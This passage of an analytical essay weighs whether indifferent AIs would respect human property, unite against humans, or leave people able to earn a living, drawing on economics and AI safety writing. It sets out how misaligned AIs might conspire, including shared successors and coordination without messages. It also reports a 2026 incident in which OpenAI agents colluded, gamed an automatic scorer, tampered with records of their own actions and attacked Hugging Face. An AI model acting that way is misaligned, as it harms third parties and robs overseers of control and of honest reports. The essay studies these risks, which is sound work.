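Inflation and share issues could have a similar effect. If the AIs that controlled the currency created enough money to raise prices by 20% a year, cash savings would lose half their value in about four years. The power company could double its number of shares and give the new ones to its AI managers, which would halve the schoolteacher's stake. She could protect herself against inflation by owning shares, but only investors with enough votes could stop the company from issuing new ones. AI investors would have reason to forbid this if it would shrink their stakes too.

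*On Owning Galaxies* adds that a sufficiently advanced AI could persuade people to sign everything away in a legally binding contract. The law might well forbid fraud, because less capable AIs would also want protection from cleverer swindlers. But it would probably be designed to stop the tricks that fool those AIs, and a contract they could see through might still fool any human.

### Whether today's owners would still be owners

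A more basic danger than any of these is that AIs might never recognise present ownership at all. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that assumes they would. The argument is that once AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, all existing fortunes will grow at the same rate, so the distribution of wealth will stay roughly as it was. Some people have concluded that shares in AI companies could one day buy whole galaxies.

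*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the claim that AIs would respect human property. It describes property rights as entries in government databases that last only while someone with enough power enforces them. Having many AIs would not change the conclusion, because they could recognise one another's property, much as countries recognise one another under international law, and humans would not be part of the agreement. Even an AI that cared about people would have no particular reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took power.

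In the comments, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defended the survival of property as one possibility among many. In his scenario, developers give AIs written rules to obey the law, and the AIs follow them. Rich people and governments want to keep the existing order, and nobody has time to replace it. But this scenario depends on obedient AIs. If AI is misaligned, he wrote, "obviously nobody gets anything." Another commenter cited work by the economists Harold Demsetz and Mancur Olson to suggest that people often accept property rights to escape constant conflict. That is a reason for AIs to want some system of property, but they might not let current owners keep what they have.

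Assadi expects AIs to keep human property law because there would be no point at which they set up a legal system from scratch. He thinks the first AIs will be fairly easy to align, and that later generations will gradually drift away from human values as people and AIs choose which systems to copy. By the time many AIs were indifferent to people, they would already hold shares, debts and land under laws inherited from humans. Replacing those laws would put their own holdings in doubt while they argued over the new ones. If he is right, human owners would benefit from the AIs' reluctance to reopen the question of who owns what. But the AIs could tax humans, or make a narrow exception to humans' property rights, without reopening that question.

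## Whether many AIs would unite against humans

To exclude humans from ownership, the AIs would have to agree among themselves, unless one of them was strong enough to do it alone. Each AI would need some way to trust the others to keep the agreement. The AIs would also have to prefer taking from humans to taking from one another.

### Whether one AI would outgrow the rest

AIs that start out roughly equal could become very unequal if their software improved itself. The size of the gap would depend on Davidson and Eth's *r*, the number of software doublings per doubling of research effort.

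The following illustration uses invented numbers. AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so software that is twice as efficient gets twice as much research done each month. The first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If *r* is 2, the second doubling needs 1.41 times as much new research as the first, but the AIs now work twice as fast, so it takes 4.2 months. The third takes 3 months, and the doublings keep getting shorter until the software reaches some physical limit. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much new research as the one before, so the second takes 12 months and the third 24.

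A rival with the same chips starts six months later. The table shows how many times more efficient the leader's software is than the rival's.

| *r* | After 6 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 |

With equal chips and no shared research, a short head start grows into a huge lead only if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, the latecomer gradually catches up in relative terms.

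Nobody has measured *r* well. Assadi puts the most trust in a study of the chess program Stockfish, which counted the changes programmers made to its code and gave the lowest of the estimates he reviewed for software. Other studies used much cruder measures of research effort, such as the number of computer science degrees awarded in Britain. Outside software, estimates for soybean yields are usually below 1, while those for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5.

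Assadi's estimate of a 5% to 10% chance of a software-only explosion partly reflects how hard it would be for AIs to produce all their own data. An AI can learn more about chess by playing against itself, but it cannot learn geography that way. The estimate is a personal judgement and covers only one way for an AI to pull ahead. An AI could also buy most of the world's chips, or take over its rivals one at a time.

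The slower path that he expects depends on how uneven AI skills are. People who are good at one mental task are usually good at others. AI test scores also tend to rise and fall together, but in a different pattern. Assadi noted at the start of 2026 that AIs could solve olympiad problems but struggled to book flights. Examples like this go out of date quickly, and they compare AIs with humans rather than with one another. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at language puzzles, as he says, the best AI might be best at most things, which would make it easier for one AI to dominate the others.

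### What would make a joint plan hold

If several powerful AIs remained, they would face two obstacles to agreement that, according to bargaining theory, even perfectly rational parties face. One is private information. Suppose the AIs running the valley's power company and its bank plan to seize all human-owned land and divide it. Each wants to know what the other can contribute, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a bigger share and to hide its weaknesses from a possible future enemy.

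The other obstacle is that the two systems may be unable to commit to sharing the land. Once they have it, the bank's system might use its control of the records to register everything in its own name. The power company's system can predict this and refuse to take part, even though both would gain from an honest split.

Barnett's hope that humans and AIs would make peace is based on the same theory. A method that helped AIs trust one another might therefore also help them make peace with humans, if humans could use it.

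Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues in *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* that humans could not live alongside many advanced AIs that do not care about human welfare. The post is a reply to people who hope to control misaligned AIs by setting them against one another, for example by having one supervise another. Ruthenis expects the AIs to conspire instead, and describes several ways they might.

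**Inspecting code or weights.** An AI could let the others examine its code or its weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves). This would prove its good faith only if the others could predict from these how it would act in new situations. They would also need to know that the copy they examined was the one in charge, and that nobody would change it later. Assadi doubts that inspection would remove every obstacle, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Ruthenis expects superintelligent AIs to overcome this by learning to state their own goals exactly. Humans would still be unable to prove their intentions, and no AI would have a reason to teach them how. Assadi and Ruthenis could both be right, because AIs might become powerful long before they could read one another's weights.

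Assadi discusses "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design jointly to enforce it. Ruthenis imagines a more extreme version, in which the AIs build a successor whose goals are a weighted sum of theirs and give it everything they own. If the power company's system contributed 60% of the resources and the bank's system 40%, the successor would give their goals those same weights. Neither system could cheat the other afterwards, because neither would own anything.

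For this to work, every party would have to be able to check the design for hidden back doors, and the enforcer would have to be stronger than any of them. Ruthenis admits that each AI would have a chance to sabotage the successor during construction, but notes that humans sometimes make treaties and that cryptography might provide guarantees. The less skilled AIs would have good reason to refuse to join, since they could not check what the others had built. If they all joined anyway, the result would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, leaving no separate AIs to fear being robbed next.

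**Relying on similar reasoning.** Copies of one AI might cooperate without an enforcer because each could predict what the others would do. Ruthenis extends this argument to AIs with different origins. In any situation, some action best serves an agent's goals, so agents should reason more alike as they get better at reasoning. Each AI could then predict the others by examining its own thinking, and they could form a conspiracy without exchanging a message. Humans would be excluded because they reason differently.

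How similar the AIs would have to be to keep a deal with each other depends on the payoffs. Suppose two conspirators face the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, with breaking the deal treated as attacking, and let *p* be the probability that the other AI makes the same choice. The expected payoff is 3,000*p* for keeping the deal and 1,000*p* + 5,000(1 − *p*) for breaking it. Keeping it is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

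Exact copies in the same situation would easily pass this test, but AIs with different training and different information might not. The calculation also assumes that an AI should treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose, which decision theorists have long disputed. An AI that treated the other's choice as fixed would break the deal regardless of *p*. Even AIs determined to cooperate would still have to guess the same way of dividing the land. Assadi says only that the significance of this kind of coordination is unclear.

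Two copies of an AI that only wants to maximize the number of paperclips would have nothing to divide, because each would value the other's paperclips as much as its own. But if each copy wanted wealth for itself, they would compete as much as two strangers. The number of AIs therefore matters less than how many different goals they have and whether those goals conflict.

### Where the line would fall

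Ruthenis also makes a simpler argument that doesn't depend on mind-reading. Powerful parties often exploit weaker ones together, even though they hate each other, because they can negotiate with each other faster than with their victims. In the example, two industrial nations want to colonise the same territory, and a member of a local tribe makes one of them a good offer of help against the other. But the two nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe, and in one of those meetings the rival learns of the plan and makes a better offer. The nations then divide the territory.

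A reader objected that rival colonisers mostly fought one another and that different native peoples chose different sides. The reader suspected that the Cherokees did better than the Susquehannock and the Pequot partly because of the allies they chose. When Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples had ended up better off by playing the powers against each other, the reader did not claim that they generally had. The history makes a single alliance of the strong against the weak look less likely, but it shows that the weak can lose even when the strong are divided.

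The same reader expected AIs that partly shared human values to form an alliance around those values against the misaligned AIs. This may be the most likely way for a mixed alliance to form, but it requires some AIs that care about people. If the AIs were all indifferent, humans would have to offer an alliance something useful, such as land, legal authority or knowledge of a place. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that agents with power over one another can settle into arrangements other than conquest. Such arrangements would also help humans only while they have some power.

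Assadi argues that coalitions would include both AIs and humans, based on what causes wars of extermination. He thinks these wars usually result from an irrational ideology, or from forces built as a deterrent and then used to keep the threat credible. Indifferent AIs are unlikely to have an ideology of hating humans, and he sees no reason why a struggle for credibility should divide the world into AIs and humans. But he expects some coalitions to consist entirely of AIs once humans are fully obsolete. Humans left out of every coalition would have no one committed to defending them, though they would not necessarily be targeted.

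Humans could therefore lose their property even if the AIs never united. In the earlier illustration, one AI seized a town worth 0.1% of all wealth, and the danger to the property system cost the other AIs nearly 1% in total. If there were 99 others of equal size, each would expect to lose about 0.01%. Stopping the thief might cost 0.1% in total. The others would gain by sharing that cost, but none would gain by paying all of it, and each would prefer that the others pay.

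Assadi argues that AIs would deter this sort of theft by policing one another, which requires them to coordinate fairly well. But if they coordinated too well, they could rob humans together and still trust one another afterwards. Courts and police inherited from human society could help by making ordinary enforcement easier than designing a new conspiracy, provided that the rules they enforce still covered humans.

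### Whether AI systems favour one another

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models favour goods that other models have described. The researchers collected human-written texts about 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write their own versions. The same five models then chose between a human's text and a model's text for each item. Each pair appeared in both orders, because some models tend to choose whatever comes first. Human judges, who were not told which texts were human-written, made the same kind of choice for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

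The table shows how often each group chose the model's text.

| | GPT-4's text, human judges | GPT-4's text, models | GPT-3.5's text, human judges | GPT-3.5's text, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The difference is largest for products and disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Only 13 research assistants judged the texts, six for each kind, so the human figures are rough. Yu (2025) objected in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the texts carried no label, so the models may not have been responding to AI authorship itself. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Reply to Yu et al* that the human product descriptions and abstracts were real and typically written by experts. That makes careless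 human writing a less likely explanation, but it does not show that the models recognised one another.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed 21,828 of the original choices and found no clear sign that models favour their own texts more than those of other models. After adjusting for differences in how attractive each model's texts were and how often each model chose model-written text, the preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The design had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of 5 points, so a large preference is unlikely. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not especially favour each other's texts either, although a single pair is a weak test of whether models from the same company do so.

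In a different experiment from 2024, four models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one written by a model, and Żatuchin did find a 14.8-point preference for the model-written passages. But those passages also tend to repeat what the model would have answered without them, so the preference may come from their content rather than from who wrote them.

Preferring the same kind of prose falls far short of an alliance. The models gave up nothing to help one another, and a human seller could gain the same advantage by asking a model to write her advertisement. Still, if AIs did most of the buying, sellers who wrote their own advertisements would lose customers without any AI intending to harm them.

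### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents colluded during an OpenAI cybersecurity test in which many of them worked for days at a time. A reader of Ruthenis's post had been tempted to predict that collusion between AIs would remain science fiction, because companies can have a model answer one request and then forget it, so that it has no information about who is asking or whether anyone is watching.

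*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account of how AI agents started by OpenAI worked together, including in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had tasks that could not be completed as instructed, and they worked together to find a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the main period of the attack,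 over 90% quickly took part.

The agents organised themselves without a human plan. One agent sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of the 30 agents that investigators sampled had received work that could be traced to it. The agents invented ways to reserve shared equipment, veto one another's actions and prove who had sent a message. These rules often worked, but not always. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then went ahead when none of them answered.

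Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, but agreed to run it after another agent reminded it that its own chances were already poor and that the result could help hundreds. Another abandoned a risky test because the likely benefit did not justify the danger to its own task. The agents could persuade one another to make sacrifices, but mostly when the one making the sacrifice believed it would probably fail its own task anyway.

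About 95% of the agents were copies of a single internal model, and the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore strong evidence that near-copies can coordinate quickly, but much weaker evidence about AIs that different companies have trained to pursue different goals. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they were willing to follow requests from strangers.

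The agents did not divide the world into AIs and humans, either. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even when they tampered with records of their own actions. They attacked a company because they thought it had useful information. Their reasoning showed they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but this stopped very few of them. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and a reader of *Brief independent investigation* asked for its name so people could honour it.

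The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The messages themselves support the broad facts well, but claims about the agents' motives are less certain.

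These agents lasted for hours or days and owned nothing the others could seize. They also had little to divide, because a trick that helped one agent pass could help all the others. AIs with savings and lasting goals would have more to lose if a conspiracy failed and more to quarrel about if it succeeded. The incident therefore hardly tests Assadi's claim that fear for their own property would restrain such AIs, but it makes plans that rely on keeping AIs from talking to one another look much less safe.

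In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot. A reader suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication useful, which is a simpler explanation than loyalty between AIs. If so, the same agents might have hidden their discoveries from one another had only ten of them been able to pass.

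## Whether human work would still pay for food, land and energy

Even if AIs robbed no one, people without savings would have to earn enough to buy food. AIs that were better at every job might still hire them because of comparative advantage, but the wages might not cover the cost of subsistence. That would depend on how easily the AIs could make more AIs and how much they wanted the land and energy used to feed people.

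### Two goods and two kinds of worker

Suppose that in an hour, an AI can make 1,000 units of good A or 100 of good B, while a human can make 1 of A or 5 of B. The AI is better at making both, but it gives up 10 units of A for each unit of B it makes, while the human gives up only 0.2. Both therefore gain from trading at any price between 0.2 and 10 units of A per unit of B. At the top of that range, the human sells an hour's output of B for 50 units of A, fifty times what she could make alone in that hour.

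The money value of this wage depends on the supply of AI hours. If the supply is fixed and many buyers compete for it, an AI hour might cost $1,000. If anyone can always buy another AI hour for $1, a human who charged more than a cent for a unit of B would have no customers. The table shows the most she could earn in each case, and how long she would have to work to buy a day's food if the land and energy used to produce it cost $5.

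| | AI hour costs $1,000 | AI hour costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of A | $1 | 0.1 cents |
| Highest price of B | $10 | 1 cent |
| Human's hourly wage | $50 | 5 cents |
| Wage measured in A | 50 units | 50 units |
| Work needed for $5 of food | 6 minutes | 100 hours |

Her comparative advantage is the same in both cases, and so is her wage measured in A, because cheap AI labour makes A cheap too. She goes hungry in the second case because AI labour has not made land and energy cheap. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* wrote, "Comparative advantage alone doesn't mean you get to eat." *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that the principle does not determine how many jobs there will be or who will receive the gains from trade.

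### If computing power stays scarce

The best-known optimistic argument is in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024). He argued that humans could still have well-paid work because AIs could be so productive at some tasks that using them for anything else would be a waste. When he reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes a similar argument, based on humans being limited by time and AIs by computing power.

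Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of paid work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. They recognise that an AI, unlike Alice, could copy itself. Its time would then cost little, and it would try to save whatever limited the number of copies it could make.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that trade can last if the AI is short of a resource that human workers use little of, and if it always has a valuable use for more of that resource. Their imaginary AI that wants to discover prime numbers meets the second condition because there are infinitely many primes. If it is short of chips, it gains by hiring people to maintain its servers and paying them in energy. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and they expect it to seize the world's power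 production and "let humans starve in the dark".

A rough calculation suggests that an AI short of energy could get more work from a piece of land by powering robots than by feeding people. A field typically turns less than 1% of its sunlight into food, while solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. The land that feeds one 100-watt human body could therefore supply at least 2,000 watts of electricity if it were covered with panels. That is 48 kilowatt-hours a day, or 6 for each hour of an eight-hour shift. If a robot and its computer drew 1 kilowatt and worked as fast as a person, they would do the same job with a sixth of the energy.

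In 2026, the economist David Deming, dean of Harvard College, argued on his podcast *The Context Window* that human work would survive even superintelligence. He too relies on comparative advantage. He calls Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, his "friendly adversary" on whether the principle still holds when AI is free and can be copied without limit. If AI were free, which is the extreme version of the table's second column, the human could still make B, but nobody would pay her for it.

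AI labour is not yet that plentiful. *Economic impact of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most advanced models. If those agents ran around the clock, they would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million people working 40-hour weeks, well below the size of the world's workforce. But the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models, so the scarcity may not last even if chip production stops growing.

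### Workers that factories can make

Byrnes, who disagreed with Barnett about giving AIs legal freedom, argues in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) that two reliable rules of economics cannot both hold for advanced AI. When the number of workers grows, people find new things for them to do, so labour stays valuable. When demand for a manufactured product grows, firms build more factories and learn to make it more cheaply, so its price eventually falls. An AI that can run companies and operate robots is both a worker and a manufactured product, so the first rule implies that its labour will stay valuable and the second implies that its price will eventually fall.

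The price of AI labour would therefore depend on whether new uses for it appear faster than new chips, power stations and robots are built. Smith's argument holds only if the new uses keep appearing faster. But a high price would make it very profitable to build more AIs, which would tend to bring the price down.

Byrnes guesses that running an AI as capable as a human would cost well under 10 cents an hour, and less as production grew. A human who had to match that price could not buy food. He bases the guess on how much calculation a human brain does, which is uncertain. Physical work would also require a robot, which would add to the cost. Epoch AI found that since 2023, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a task that costs $30 today would cost about 18 cents in two years.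 Most jobs require more than these benchmarks measure, so the cost of replacing a whole worker may fall more slowly.

Even if an economy keeps creating jobs, people may not get them. One of Byrnes's readers imagined an economy with 100 AIs for every human. Its unemployment rate could be only 1% even if every human was out of work.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) explains why the past two centuries of automation may be a poor guide to how AGI would affect wages. Average wages have so far risen alongside automation, and most economists expect it to create at least as many opportunities as it destroys. But Barnett considers a technology that could replace workers in every task, leaving them no other task to move to.

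Wages could rise for a long time before falling. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Some work always remains for people if human tasks can be endlessly complex, but if there is a limit, perhaps because the brain has finite capacity, machines can eventually do everything. In a later talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek expected automation to raise wages up to some threshold, after which they would suddenly collapse. Good wages in the early stages of automation would therefore be weak evidence that people could earn a living later.

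### A ceiling on wages

The most careful model of the question reaches a less bleak result than Byrnes does, though it depends on a strong assumption. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes an economy that can do each kind of work with people or with computing power:

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

Here *X* is the amount of work done, *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power used for the task, and *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. Restrepo assumes that *α* eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, that total computing power grows without limit, and that markets are competitive.

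He separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, and crafts are probably supplementary. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with the rest of the growing economy. People may still do some of it alongside the machines and may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

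In the long run, nobody earns more than the value of the computing power that could replace them. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes 10 units of computing power, and each unit could produce $3 worth of goods elsewhere, a hospital will pay the nurse at most $30 an hour, because at any higher wage it would use AI instead.

The ceiling on wages stays fixed while the economy grows, so the share of income that goes to workers approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. All human brains together would perform fewer than 10²⁸. Today's computers are still far behind humanity by this rough measure. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts them at 10²² operations a second in 2025, about an eight-thousandth of even the lowest estimate for all human brains.

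Restrepo also finds that total wages never fall below their level before advanced AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much outside the zone. The podcasters Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument that AIs would find humans useful because the AIs' own time is valuable. The paper supports Smith to that extent, but its result concerns total wages, and a particular worker's wage may fall. If progress in software sets the pace of automation, her wage can drop suddenly when machines learn the last task that required her skill.

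Restrepo's most important assumption is that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He acknowledges that his reasoning fails if production also needs land or energy, because people in the AI-free zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the losses to be limited, since AI would help to expand the supply of both. He also shows that wages and rents together would still rise, which he finds reassuring because people own the land as well as their labour. This reassurance depends on people continuing to own most of the land, and it does not help a worker who rents.

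Two other papers modify the model in favour of human workers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* starts from the observation that walking and handling objects are often harder for machines than mathematics. If physical work takes machines enough computing power, people can keep it for a long time, along with a lasting share of income. They keep the work forever only if machines can never do it or if computing power stops growing.

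*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth will be the cost of having humans check AI work, because unchecked work can look useful while damaging the economy. This is a good reason to expect jobs for human checkers when AIs work for people. AIs that did not care about people would pay for checks that served their own goals, but would not need a human to judge whether those goals had been met.

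### When land is the scarce resource

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show what happens when labour multiplies and land does not. Suppose that output *Y* depends on the number of workers *L*, human or AI, and on a fixed stock *T* of land and energy sources:

*Y* = *T*⁰·³ × *L*⁰·⁷

In a competitive market, the wage is 0.7 × (*T*/*L*)⁰·³ and the rent per unit of land is 0.3 × (*L*/*T*)⁰·⁷. If AIs make the workforce a thousand times larger, wages fall to about an eighth of their old level and rents rise about 126-fold. A woman who earned $20,000 a year and could rent enough land to feed herself for $100 would then earn about $2,500, and the same land would rent for about $12,600.

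Making land less important to production does not help her pay the rent. If the exponents are 0.05 for land and 0.95 for labour, instead of 0.3 and 0.7, her wage falls by only about 30%, but rents rise about 700-fold. In both cases, an hour's wage rents a thousandth as much land as before. Technology that makes everything more productive would not help her either, because it would raise wages and rents by the same proportion.

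Rents would rise much less than in this formula if AIs could easily do without the land people use, for example by putting their solar panels in deserts or in space. People would also need less land if indoor farms could grow more food per hectare. So Restrepo's optimism about land and energy is reasonable as long as AIs are adding new sources faster than they use them up. But the wage models don't guarantee that AIs would keep doing so, or that indifferent AIs would leave the old farmland to people once they had a use for it.

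Owners are in a different position. Rising rents make a landowner richer, and someone who grows food on her own field doesn't need to pay rent. Bostrom expected automation to enrich people who own capital. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that it will probably make most people much better off, even if wages fall below subsistence. The essay appeared on the site of Mechanize, a company that is trying to automate work and so has an interest in that conclusion. Without redistribution, the conclusion holds only for people who own enough, and only if the AIs respect their property.

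### Work that people buy because a human does it

Chess programs have been better than any human for decades, but people still pay to watch humans play. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, includes the "relational sector" as one candidate for what will stay scarce. In this sector, contact with another person is part of what the customer is buying.

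Restrepo doubts that the human touch will matter as much as people think. He imagines an AI that is as good as the best therapists and available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He assumes that enough computing power can make up for whatever the machine lacks. This is plausible for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well. It is not true of a chess championship between humans, because more computing power would not make the machine human.

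As AI makes other goods cheaper, Salib and Goldstein note, slow human services like these can take a growing share of spending. Agriculture and manufacturing similarly shrank as a share of the economy when they became more efficient. Economists call this a Baumol effect. It depends on customers who want those services and can pay for them, and in an economy where AIs own nearly everything, AIs have most of the money.

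People could still buy from one another, but that would only move money around among them. Suppose that people as a group receive $100 in dividends from AI companies, and that they spend 20 cents of every dollar on one another's work and 80 cents on goods made by AIs. They would spend $20 of the dividends on one another's work, then $4 of those wages, and so on, for a total of $25 in wages. Without the dividends, the wages would stop once people had spent their savings. Byrnes also concludes that if people can earn money only by pleasing human customers, their collective wealth will dwindle to nothing as they buy from AIs. They could avoid this by buying only from one another, but they would need their own land and energy to do it.

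AIs might want human work for its own sake, even if they did not value human welfare. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing could come to prefer that humans do certain tasks. Even a weak preference might earn people a lot. If the AI economy were 100 times the size of today's world economy and AIs spent a thousandth of their income on human work, people would earn a tenth of what the world produces now. That might roughly feed everyone at today's food prices, but not if land had become 100 times more expensive.

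But there is no known reason why most AIs would have it, and an economy like Critch's production web could do without human customers.

### What happened to working horses

Horses are the usual counterexample to the claim that comparative advantage always preserves work. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960. Horses still had plenty of work after canals and railways were built, but tractors and motor vehicles with internal combustion engines kept improving until they could do almost everything a horse could, and they eventually replaced horses in nearly every productive role.

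Many people cited horses as a counterexample to an essay by the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who had argued that advanced AI would not make human labour worthless. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) summarises their objection that horses must have had a comparative advantage in something, but their numbers collapsed anyway. The table at the start of this section shows how both can be true. A horse could still pull a cart in 1960, but a farmer would keep it only if its work was worth more than the cost of its feed and stabling, and he could use the land that grew the feed for something else.

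The comparison with horses best shows that a comparative advantage does not guarantee a living, since the horses' advantage did not cover the cost of their feed. It is weaker as a forecast of human employment, because horses did only a few kinds of work, mostly pulling and carrying, while people can learn new trades when machines take over old ones. That ability would protect people from machines with narrow skills, but not from AIs that could learn every new trade sooner and more cheaply.

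Employment data cannot yet show how far AI will replace human workers the way engines replaced horses. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, asks when that would happen and calls the evidence mixed. Payroll records show fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. But this evidence comes from the early stages of automation, when wages can rise or fall in Korinek's model and people still own the companies and do most of the buying.

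Owners also controlled how many horses were bred, so the horse population could shrink without mass starvation. If human wages fell below the cost of subsistence, people would have to live on savings, charity or public support while their population shrank, or go hungry. Unlike horses, however, people can own land. A person who owns the field that grows her food can keep eating when nobody will hire her, as long as the AIs leave the field alone.

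## When AI production could run without people

Even if AIs employed very few people, they might be unable to keep running without them. Production would still require replacing failed chips, repairing power lines after storms, and mining copper for new machines. As long as any of this work required humans, AIs that did not care about human welfare would have a selfish reason to keep some people alive.

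### What an AI population would need

That reason would no longer hold if the AIs became self-sufficient and could keep multiplying after every human had died. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) goes through the work the AIs would have to do. Cotra's test covers machinery as well as software, because AIs need chips to run on, an industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry.

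Electricity would be the most urgent need. Robots would have to maintain the power stations and data centres, and eventually replace them. For a while, the AIs could fit more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient. After that, they would need more chips. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers (the thin discs that chips are made on) and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print the patterns with light. The new chips would need new data centres and power stations. The robots would also need factories to make spare parts and more robots.

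If production grew to a large scale, the AIs would also run short of some materials and have to find substitutes. They might have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect their power grids from geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances the Sun causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Cotra expects all this to require science well beyond what humans know now.

One missing skill could stop the whole system. Suppose the valley's AIs can do everything except repair the large transformers at the power station. They might run for years without people, but once enough transformers had burnt out, the mine and the data centres would stop. The AI that runs the mine would depend on the human repairers even if it had never employed a human itself. Any AI that killed those repairers would eventually cut off the other AIs' electricity, so the others would have good reason to prevent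 it.

AIs could have the necessary skills and still fail the test. If humans still ran the power stations because nobody had installed robots there, the AIs might be unable to build enough robots to replace them before the grid failed. Cotra expects automation to lag behind the AIs' skills by no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would automate as soon as they could. She also expects a period in which a few people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody knows whether the AIs could manage without them. That uncertainty would give people a little extra protection, since an AI that got rid of them and turned out to need them would not survive either.

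### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Another post by Cotra in Planned Obsolescence describes how an industry might come to need people less and less. In every major industry so far, removing the humans would end all output. Modern farms could produce very little without tractors and harvesters, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would sit unused and everyone would starve.

An industry reaches what Cotra calls adequacy when its machines could produce anything at all by themselves, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the humans would, and supremacy when removing the humans would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human who helps a chess program can only slow it down.

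The following table uses invented numbers for a copper mine that produces 100 tonnes a day when people and machines work together.

| | Tonnes a day without people | Tonnes a day without machines |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 5 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 5 |
| Parity | 6 | 5 |
| Supremacy | 101 | 5 |

At parity, the mine would still lose 94% of its output if the people disappeared. Parity shows only that the machines matter more, and in an industry that already depends heavily on machines, people can still matter a great deal at that point. Chip-making is an extreme case because nobody can make an advanced chip by hand. If lithography machines count as machines, output without any machines is already zero, so parity would arrive at the same moment as adequacy. The comparison is more informative if it counts only AI systems and the robots they control.

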